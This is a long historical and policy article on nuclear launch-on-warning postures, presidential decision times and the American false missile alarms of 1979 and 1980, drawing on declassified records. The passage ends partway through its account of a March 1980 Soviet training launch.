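# Launch on Warning and Human Judgment in Nuclear Decisions Made in Minutes

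## What launch on warning is and why states prepare for it

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an enemy attack but before any enemy warhead has exploded. The United States and Russia both have missiles ready for it, and American officials believe China is developing the ability. Long-range missiles take 15 to 30 minutes to reach their targets, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a foreign policy institute. A leader who wants to fire before they land therefore has minutes to decide, relying only on instrument readings and the officers who interpret them. Officials have argued since the late 1950s about whether any government should plan to act this way. The idea appeals to states first because of where they keep their weapons.

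### Why fixed silos create pressure to fire early

The largest nuclear powers divide their long-range weapons among three kinds of force. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are based on land, many of them in silos, which are reinforced underground tubes with heavy lids. Submarines carry missiles and hide at sea. Bombers are based at airfields that a single warhead could destroy, but they can take off on a warning and, unlike ballistic missiles, turn back if the warning proves false.

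A missile silo cannot be hidden or moved, so an attacker can aim at it years in advance. Thick concrete protected the missile inside as long as enemy missiles were inaccurate. Then engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, so an attacker could hope to destroy several silos with each missile. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran American official and arms negotiator, worried that the Soviet SS-9, a very large ICBM, would soon threaten American silos in this way. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records, lists the alternatives Nitze saw: build a force able to strike first, adopt launch on warning, or abandon land-based missiles and move entirely to sea.

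Even planners who trusted the silos to survive an attack had reason to want the missiles launched quickly. In the 1960s the main targets of the Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, were some 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and similar places that planners called "time-urgent". A warhead would achieve little if it hit an airfield after the bombers had left.

Submarines and bombers reduce this pressure. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president could delay a response because bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and submarine missiles might survive an attack. The argument over launch on warning is therefore mostly about missiles in silos.

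### What a leader knows under each posture

The simplest alternative to launch on warning is to ride out an attack, which means waiting until it has landed and retaliating with the forces that survive. By then the leader knows that the attack was real and has some idea of its size, where it came from and what it hit. But the state would have lost many silos, and perhaps the leader or the communications needed to give an order.

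Launching on warning saves a state's missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but its leaders must decide before they know for certain that an attack is under way. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, distinguished between a warning and a confirmed attack in 1958 while working out when Washington could consult London before firing. If bombs were already falling, Fearey saw no need for consultation and no time for it. If there was only a sensor warning, there "might be time" to talk, including about whether the warning was accurate.

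"Launch under attack" is a confusing term because the United States and the Soviet Union used it differently. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as launching after a warning and before the first impact, which is the same as launch on warning. In Soviet usage it meant launching after the first warheads had exploded while others were still on their way. Those explosions give a leader evidence that a faulty sensor could not produce, but little idea of how large the attack will be. This method requires missiles that can survive nearby nuclear explosions and still fly. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces whom the National Security Archive consulted, put the Soviet launch time after such a strike at two and a half to three minutes, with a pause of 90 seconds and a launch cycle of 60 seconds.

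American usage was also somewhat inconsistent. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, sometimes reserved "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for confirmation. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, proposed a launch based on "attack assessment", which would require better information than a satellite warning. They left open whether this information had to include confirmed reports of explosions on American soil.

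### Infrared satellites, radars and the two-sensor rule

An infrared satellite can detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor soon after launch. It can show where the missile started and roughly how many others were launched with it. But the motor stops after a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space with no plume to detect. Radar can track a coasting warhead by bouncing radio waves off it, and the track shows where the warhead will land. The curve of the Earth blocks most radars, though, until the missile has climbed over the horizon. American satellites of the 1970s were expected to give nearly 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet ICBM attack, compared with about 15 for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars from the early 1960s.

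Neither kind of sensor is reliable enough on its own. In 1969 White House analyst Lawrence Lynn told national security adviser Henry Kissinger that half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false. That radar bounced its signals off the upper atmosphere to reach beyond the horizon. Lynn expected the new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, which is still too many when a false alarm might start a nuclear war.

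Dual phenomenology guards against false alarms by requiring two kinds of sensor that use different physics to detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. If a satellite system and a radar system each raised one ten-minute false alarm a year, at random times, the two alarms would overlap about once in 26,000 years. In a declassified study, analysts at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas used similar reasoning and called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal".

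That arithmetic holds only if the two alarms are independent. It also leaves out faults in the computers that combine and display the reports. The best-known American false alarm, in November 1979, began in a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command. Officers established that it was false by checking the sensors. The rule also delays confirmation, because the radars detect an ICBM many minutes after the satellites do.

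### How the United States adopted the option

The early American version of launch on warning used bombers. *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) describes a Strategic Air Command plan called Positive Control, which President Eisenhower approved in 1958. On an alarm, nuclear-armed bombers would take off and circle at "failsafe" points in the Arctic, near Soviet territory, until their crews were ordered to attack or return home. A false alarm would waste fuel and cause some concern in Moscow.

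Missiles offered no such halfway point. Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised Eisenhower on science, argued in 1959 that infrared sensors could give enough time for missiles to be "fired before they are destroyed". A year later, the planning staff of the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's evidence alone. They asked for a reliable bomb alarm system that would register actual hits, and so were in effect arguing for launch under attack in the Soviet sense.

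Robert McNamara, defense secretary under President Kennedy, seems to have held both views. In 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But according to a witness, he also told an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if avoiding it required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. That was the rival approach, to own so many weapons that enough of them would survive an attack. Congress and the Air Force got 1,000 Minutemen. The missiles used solid fuel and could launch quickly. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first twenty would be able to launch within thirty seconds once on normal alert.

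By 1968, Strategic Air Command planners feared what they called pindown: Soviet submarines might explode warheads above the Minuteman fields so that no missile could safely launch while heavier Soviet missiles were on their way. The planners judged firing on warning "the best military answer" but "politically unacceptable". The National Security Archive suggests the objection was probably that it would loosen the president's control. The planners expected this objection to weaken as sensors and command procedures improved.

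In the 1970s, American missile crews rehearsed launch on warning, while senior officials preferred to keep the declared policy vague. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later the posture's best-known critic, recalled rehearsing such a launch a hundred times. At a White House meeting in December 1975, Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States had a launch-on-warning policy, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it "not to our disadvantage" to look irrational.

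The case for a formal launch-on-warning option was that it would deter an attack. If Soviet planners expected their warheads to hit empty silos, they would have nothing to gain by attacking them, even if no president ever meant to launch. Harold Brown made this argument in 1970, seven years before he became President Carter's defense secretary. In 1978 his analysts accepted it in part, writing that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". The argument's weakness is that even a bluff requires working equipment and trained crews, which would respond as readily to a false alarm as to a real attack.

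The option entered the American nuclear war plan on October 1, 1979, under the official name "launch under attack." At first it committed only Minuteman missiles. William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, wanted it removed. He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American silos were under attack, and pointed out that the plan aimed the missiles largely at Soviet silos that would by then be empty. The option stayed, and planners added bombers and submarine missiles to it during the 1980s.

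Neither President Carter nor President Reagan made launch on warning American policy. Carter's 1980 nuclear directive, PD-59, called for pre-planned options for it while stating that it was not the policy. Reagan's 1981 directive, NSDD-13, ruled out relying on it in an "irrevocable manner" but aimed to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1981 that launch on warning was unlikely to work, either in a surprise attack or with American forces already on high alert. In the high-alert case, submarine missiles would hit the command system three and a half minutes after the first of them broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time.

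### Having the option and relying on it

A state has the option to launch on warning if its sensors, communications and missiles can act in time, and it relies on that option if its retaliation would fail without it. Since Reagan, American officials have claimed that the United States has the option but does not rely on it. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) states that the country can launch during an attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. Under the same document, the ICBMs remain on day-to-day alert, and planners are to keep reducing any pressure to launch while under attack.

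Critics focus more on how the system runs than on declared policy. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Blair describing American and Russian command systems as "geared to launch on warning" and the procedure as "going to war by checklist". Lewis, an arms control scholar, answers that American policy is not to rely on launch on warning, but shares the worry about how people would perform under such strain. The two positions are compatible. Submarines at sea make the official denial believable, since a president who waits would still have weapons left, but they don't slow a procedure built and rehearsed for speed.

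The United States shows no sign of giving up the option. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll, who now heads US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in nuclear operations, opposed lowering the alert level of the ICBMs and called the current level "critical". The Pentagon was drafting new guidance in August 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), it will put more weight on limited nuclear strikes in regional wars and may reduce the strategic forces' role in destroying enemy weapons. Neither change would by itself take the ICBMs off alert.

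Russia's written policy is more permissive. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable information" that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory, a condition quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* records the same condition in the 2020 version. The condition permits launching on warning but does not require it. It is harder to judge how far Moscow relies on launch on warning. The Carnegie Endowment found no explicit Soviet or Russian commitment to retaliating only after an attack, though Russia has mobile launchers and submarines that could survive one. Historians still dispute whether the Soviet Union would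 have fired on warning.

China is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, likens to launch on warning. China "probably made progress" toward it in 2024 and will probably keep refining it through the decade, according to the report as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably confirm the detection, which would give China a two-sensor system much like the American and Russian ones.

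Less is certain about the missiles. China has dug three new silo fields with room for up to 320 solid-fueled ICBMs, and the Pentagon believes that more than 100 of the silos now hold missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation, an American policy institute, the Pentagon also believes that these missiles are "very likely" there to support the counterstrike, and that China practiced the necessary rapid firing in December 2024 by launching several ICBMs in quick succession. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists, which monitors the fields with commercial satellite images, has not found enough evidence to confirm that so many silos are full. The Pentagon may be using intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

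## Where the thirty minutes go: the American decision timeline

A Russian ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but a president who wanted to launch on warning would have only two to twelve minutes to decide, according to published estimates. Before that, sensors have to detect the attack, officers have to judge whether it is real, and someone has to find the president and explain the options. After the decision, the missiles still need time to get out of their silos.

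To see where the time goes, suppose Russia fires many ICBMs at the Minuteman silos in the middle of the night, US time, with no crisis beforehand.

### Detection and the first report

Infrared satellites should detect the missiles shortly after launch, and radars would detect them later. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, coastal Pave Paws radars would detect any submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and the northern radars would detect the ICBMs several minutes after that. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have evidence from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact, or five to ten minutes into a 30-minute flight.

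According to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor reports to make a preliminary assessment of whether North America is under nuclear missile attack. In a fictional scene in War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, the warning officer has less than two. If the three minutes start with the satellite signal, crews would have to assess an ICBM attack before radar could detect it. They would have only the satellite data and whatever they know about the international situation.

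*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), which examines a partly redacted 2011 manual from Strategic Command, describes three parts to their job in those minutes. They must distinguish a missile from background noise such as an aurora or solar glare, work out from its position and direction whether it threatens the United States or its allies, and pass the result to the command centers. According to the manual, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never reduce it to zero. Commanders in regional wars have chosen to accept more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so soon. For an attack on North America, the manual requires warning that is both timely and "unambiguous", a standard that is hard to meet in a three-minute assessment.

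This first report matters greatly because the people who join later have little means of checking it. It determines whether more senior officials join the discussion, and a president hears the conclusion rather than seeing the sensor data. In 1970 a review panel on the Pentagon's organization, quoted by the National Security Archive, thought it possible that "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress until nuclear explosions confirmed it. Podvig, by contrast, argues that American warning systems have such a good reputation that operators might not question a false alarm that looked credible.

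### The three levels of conference

While the crews are still assessing the signal, the command posts begin talking to one another in a formal emergency call. In 1980 there were three levels of call, which Hart and Goldwater described as follows:

- A **missile display conference** linked the duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.
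- A **threat assessment conference** brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also set off the first steps to protect American forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for takeoff.
- A **missile attack conference** brought in all the senior officials, including the president.

By October 1980, officers had never convened a missile attack conference, but since the start of 1979 they had held thousands of missile display conferences and four threat assessment conferences.

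The names have changed since then, and the 2011 manual refers to a National Event Conference and a National Threat Conference. The calls have also become more flexible, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. Any senior participant, including the president, can now convene a conference. Advisers will usually have conferred among themselves before the president joins.

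Blair reported that Strategic Command sometimes begins the process before anyone has confirmed an attack, or even before a foreign missile has launched. This gives the president more time to decide, but the information is less reliable. As a result, officers had notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times in the decade or so before 2018, whereas no Cold War false alarm had reached a president.

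Blair wrote that in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

### What the president is told, and who else has a say

The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options for retaliation and their likely consequences. In some high-threat situations this briefing may last only 30 seconds, according to Blair, after which the president has six minutes or less to "deliberate and decide".

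A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a satchel with the nuclear war plans and a one-page graphic of the main options. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also lists communication tools among its contents, but Blair wrote that it holds no communications gear. The president may ask for an option outside the prepared plans, but planners would need hours or days to develop one. With missiles in the air, the president can realistically only choose a prepared plan or wait.

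The president would probably learn about the attack itself over a voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues noted in 2019 that this might fall short of the visual aids presidents get in other emergencies, such as computer models of an approaching hurricane. The Pentagon was then developing a display to fill the gap.

The president has sole authority over the decision, so nobody else has to agree to it. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not of the chain of command. Advisers can argue with the president, and officers are obliged to follow only legal orders. But the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. It also says the secretary of defense might help confirm that the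 order came from the president, though an officer at the Pentagon could do this instead. Blair denied that the secretary has this role.

In a Princeton Alumni Weekly Q&A, Blair traced the president's sole authority to the early 1960s, when missiles that could arrive in 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine, made a quick response seem necessary. Sole authority also kept the decision out of military hands. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting it, mainly for cases in which the United States would use nuclear weapons first.

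### From the order to the launch

Once the president has chosen, officers in the Pentagon's war room ask for proof of identity. The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit", and checking it takes a few seconds. The card only identifies the president; the war room and a few other command centers hold the codes that unlock the weapons.

Staff in the war room have been listening to the conference and may already have begun to prepare the order. Completing and sending it takes a couple of minutes. Blair describes the order as shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan, the time to begin, an unlock code and an authentication code. Each crew compares the authentication code with one in its safe. If the codes match, the crew assumes that the order came from the president. Minuteman crews can then finish their checklist in a little over a minute, and as many as 400 missiles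 could be out of their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Blair estimates that submarines take about 15 minutes.

Older estimates for the Minuteman are much less consistent. In a study published by the National Security Archive, McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 11 minutes for crews to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out the order, plus four minutes for decoding and transmission. The 11 minutes surprised them, and they traced it to an Air Force rule meant to stop any crew from launching before all the others were ready. RAND's analysts wrote in 1975 that the missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair thought the McDonnell Douglas figure was out of date and that a launch took three minutes at most. He had done the crews' job himself, so his figure is probably the better one for their part. RAND's seven minutes also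 include the climb, which matters because a missile just above its silo is still in danger from a warhead exploding nearby.

Nobody can realistically take the order back. The war room sends it directly to the launch crews and senior commanders at the same time. Strategic Command could try to send a cancellation, but Blair judged that it would almost certainly arrive too late. Once a missile has left its silo, it cannot be recalled. Bombers could turn around during the eight hours or so they need to get near their targets, but in peacetime the Air Force does not keep them loaded with nuclear weapons.

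### Adding up the minutes

The decision window can be written as a subtraction:

decision window = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference and briefing + order and launch)

The table shows this calculation for the imagined ICBM attack, with quick and with slow radar confirmation, and for a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast. All figures are in minutes.

| | ICBM, quick confirmation | ICBM, slow confirmation | Nearby submarine |
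|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite and radar | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Warning crews' assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Order, launch and escape from the silo | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Left for the decision** | **11** | **6** | **−1** |

The ICBM detection times come from Podvig's calculation, and the assessment time is Blair's. The last step adds Blair's five minutes for launching the missiles to one minute for them to reach a safe distance. The one-minute figure comes from *A Potential Path to an Accident Involving Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Postol, 2024), a set of slides by a retired MIT professor. The two minutes for detecting a submarine missile and the five for reaching and briefing the president are illustrative assumptions. The table counts the steps one after another, although in practice some would overlap.

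In the submarine case, time runs out before the president has heard the options. If the president were already on the line and the briefing took 30 seconds, three and a half minutes would be left.

A Russian submarine missile might not arrive so soon. Blair and the Congressional Research Service both put the flight time at about 15 minutes, but Podvig wrote in 2006 that Russia did not station submarines close to the American coast and that the flight would take about 25. With the other figures unchanged, this gives the president nine minutes. Russia could move its submarines closer, though, so planners have to consider that possibility too.

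Submarine missiles could also shorten the window in an attack made mostly with ICBMs. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that these missiles could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts early on. It might then take 30 minutes for missiles to hit the silos, but only half that to hit the people and equipment needed to send the launch order.

### Why the published figures differ

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. An earlier version, which he made with his colleague Dave Schmerler, allowed four minutes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Counting down to midnight with the president* (2016). The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts estimate less than 10 minutes. In 2012, Global Zero, a disarmament group that Blair helped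 to found, put the figure at no more than 12. Blair's own estimate was at most 10 minutes in The Japan Times (2017) and six or less a few months later.

These sources all put the flight time at about half an hour. Much of their disagreement is over what counts as deciding. The Congressional Research Service's estimate of 10 minutes includes absorbing the information, reviewing the options and making the choice, while Lewis's estimate of two or three minutes covers only weighing the options. With a five-minute briefing added, Lewis's total is seven or eight minutes, which fits within the Congressional Research Service's 10.

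The decision window also depends on the time set aside for launching. In a brief on alert forces for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Andrew Brown allowed two minutes for launching ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. Subtracting only these times from a 30-minute flight leaves 28 and 18 minutes, respectively. But that time must also cover detection, assessment and briefing, and Brown quoted Global Zero's figure of twelve minutes for the decision itself. At the other extreme, the 15 minutes for launching in the McDonnell Douglas study would leave no window in the slow ICBM case above.

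Global Zero's twelve minutes and Lewis's two or three are harder to reconcile, since both are meant as upper limits. Lewis's timeline subtracts the time needed to confirm that an attack is under way, which varies more than any other part of the process. If the signal is clear, a president who is awake and close to a secure line could plausibly have about ten minutes. If the signal is confusing and the president is asleep or traveling, there might be two or three minutes, or none.

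### Whether the president has to use the window

All these figures measure the time left to fire the silo-based missiles before they are hit. Chambers and colleagues argue that a president does not have to decide within that time and can always wait and rely on the submarines. They think the pressure to launch quickly would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. They also expect officials to go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering responses, rather than move straight from warning to launch as is usually assumed. A nuclear launch would be one possible outcome among several, and they consider a massive ICBM launch against a nonexistent threat extremely unlikely.

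Blair agreed that retaliation could in theory wait for days or weeks, but he worried that the procedure pushes the president to launch sooner. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military had built procedures that "powerfully biased" the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Officers call this "jamming" the president. President Obama had told the Pentagon to look for ways to increase decision time, but according to Blair, exercises still included jamming in 2018.

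A year later Chambers and colleagues reported some improvement. The conference scripts had become more conversational and "less interrogative", and fewer training scenarios centered on a massive attack. They still recommended that the process not be designed to press the president for a decision, which suggests that Blair's complaint had some basis. They had interviewed 33 experts, including former heads of Strategic Command, and reviewed official documents on the procedures. Outsiders can check very little of either account, since the scripts and most exercise records are secret.

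How much the pressure matters depends partly on whether presidents have practiced. New presidents receive a briefing on nuclear weapons, but they don't necessarily take part in a drill. Retired Lieutenant General Dan Karbler, in a CBS interview quoted by the magazine New Politics, said he believed Ronald Reagan was the last president to join one. This is one officer's belief, not an official record, but it fits with what Chambers and colleagues found about senior advisers, most of whom had minimal exposure to the process. Military staff rehearse it routinely, so in a real attack the officers on the call would know the script, while the president might be hearing it for the first time.

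### Russian and Chinese warning times

Russia has less time than the United States, mainly because of geography. American submarines can fire from waters close to Russia, with flight times of 15 minutes or less, and Russian radars are much closer than American ones to the targets they protect. Podvig calculated in 2006 that Russia might not detect an attack until about 20 minutes before impact, and might not have confirmation from both satellites and radars until 15 to 17 minutes before, or 10 in the worst cases.

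Later estimates are similar or shorter. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War*, Cartwright and Dvorkin (2015) estimated that Russian leaders would have 10 minutes to respond to a submarine missile from the Norwegian Sea, and that American leaders would have about twice as long. Cartwright once headed US Strategic Command, and Dvorkin ran the research institute of Russia's missile forces. When they wrote, the last of Russia's older warning satellites had failed, and Russia relied on radar alone. Russia has since launched new satellites, but in 2024 Postol still estimated that radar would give only seven or eight minutes' warning of an American submarine attack. He estimated that the unavoidable steps after radar detects the missiles, including a short leadership conference, take 6 to 12 minutes, which leaves at most two minutes for further thought and in most cases none.

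These figures are less alarming because Russian leaders don't face the same decision as an American president. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a two-stage procedure. When the warning system raises an alarm, a duty officer at the General Staff sets up a call that probably includes the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the launch system physically cannot carry out a launch order until this command switches on the necessary connections. The General Staff then waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Russian territory, before the leaders decide whether to fire. If the leaders had been killed, a reserve command post could give the order.

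On this account, Russian leaders must decide in a few minutes only whether to make a launch possible. A false alarm could lead them to do so without causing a launch. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has survived from Soviet times because the geography has not changed, though he allows that some details of the procedure may have. The National Security Archive notes that Blair disagreed and considered launch on warning central to both Soviet and Russian planning. The system can technically fire on sensor data alone, and Russia's published doctrine permits this.

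The only comparable figure for China is the three to four minutes that Korda reported for alerting a command center. If the flight took 30 minutes, about 26 would remain for radar confirmation, consultation among the leaders and the launch. It is not publicly known how long each of those steps would take.

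## The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Between October 1979 and June 1980, American officers convened four threat assessment conferences, the last level of emergency call before the president joins. All four were false alarms about a missile attack. Two followed sensor reports of something in flight, and the other two began with faults in NORAD's computers while the sensors showed no attack. Officials at the White House, the Pentagon and NORAD wrote memos about these alarms, and enough of the memos are now public to follow the decisions almost minute by minute.

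### A radar report from Oregon

At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command center put William Odom on a threat assessment conference. Odom was the White House officer who wanted launch under attack removed from the war plan, and the option had been added two days earlier. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

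On the day of the call, Odom (1979) described it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. Odom wrote that it was "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and to "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president at once, but they would have had only uncertain data, "on which no confident decision could have been made".

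The rules required the duty officer at the Pentagon to call a "NUCFLASH" conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered calling one but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. A single missile aimed at open water would have been an unlikely way to start a war, but Odom's memo does not mention anyone making that point.

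A year later Hart and Goldwater reported that the radar had picked up a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had told Brzezinski that a falling space object now looked "less probable" as the cause, since the radar's software should have distinguished one from a missile. Odom thought the cause might stay uncertain indefinitely. The senators could draw on another year of investigation, but they gave no evidence for their explanation.

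Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, recorded an earlier conference at this level, in June 1978, which lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake at one of its radars. That radar was among the last in the warning sequence, which made an attack very unlikely from the start. The conference was the third of its kind that year. Yet in March 1978 Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter that the system had produced only seven false alarms since 1960, most recently in December 1976. Either all three conferences took place after March, or the Pentagon defined false alarms more narrowly.

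### Test data on live screens, November 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software at its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test called for simulating World War III on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. On November 9 part of the simulated attack appeared on the live warning display. The system automatically sent warnings to other command centers, so officers there saw the attack too.

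Brown explained the incident to Carter in a memo that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and they began the procedures for a mass missile raid. The Pentagon's command center convened a threat assessment conference. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) also received some data directly from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers at both places had noticed signs inconsistent with a real attack, and officers at NORAD began to notice them at about the same time. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none.

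According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had already alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters had taken off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, without the president or the defense secretary on board. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

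Accounts conflict over what NORAD concluded, and when. The National Security Archive reports, in the headlines to a collection of documents, that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. *November 9, 1979*, an entry on an Air Force history website, also gives eight minutes but says NORAD was by then confident there was no strategic attack. Brown told Carter that officers had judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

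The Air Force version is easier to believe. If NORAD had declared an attack after eight minutes, the next step should have been a missile attack conference, and Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had ever convened one. That December, NORAD's briefers also told Hart they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their account fits what Brown wrote about the first minute.

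It is still unclear how the test data reached the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since the data came from software NORAD was testing and moved "inexplicably" into the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported in March that after four months a review board still could not reproduce the failure or determine whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

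In November 1979, Brown assured Carter that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said it was impossible to tell from it what had happened. His note is printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a volume of government documents.

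NORAD had seen the danger of testing on its operational computers. Its briefers told Hart that it had recommended a separate computer for tests, but that the request had failed for "lack of funds".

The alarm leaked to the press, and on November 14 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev was especially concerned by reports that no top American leader had known about the alarm at the time. Washington replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In a State Department (1979) memo, Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether Americans would not also worry if they learned of a similar false alert in the Soviet Union. He added that such alerts were not rare and that there was "complacency" about handling them.

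### Whether Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning

The best-known story about the November alarm may partly describe a different night. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, told it in a 1996 memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. In his account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that no other warning system had detected a launch.

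Gates heard this from Brzezinski, so there is reason to think something like it happened. The Archive accepted the November date in 2012, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes in the computer also points to November. But three calls, with time between them to seek confirmation, would be hard to fit into an alarm that officers doubted within one minute and dismissed within about six. Carter also wrote on Brown's memo about the November alarm that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately". It would be strange if Brzezinski had come within a minute of waking the president and then not mentioned it that morning.

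The numbers and the hour in Gates's account fit June 3, 1980 better than November 1979. The June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. and lasted about half an hour, long enough for three calls. The false displays included 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, which are closer to Gates's 250 and 2,200 than is the 1,400 reported for November. Odom was listening that night too, and called the experience "eerie", according to the National Security Archive.

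Brown did not mention a call to Brzezinski in his memos to Carter about the two alarms. Brzezinski or Gates may have combined the June call with the November explanation when looking back years later. A note made on the night could disprove this guess. Either way, the story is weak evidence for how close the November alarm came to reaching the president.

### A Soviet training launch, March 1980

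The third of the four conferences concerned real missiles. In mid-March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Early in a missile's flight, a warning system can calculate only a range of places where the missile might land, which officers call a threat fan. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the fan for one of these missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

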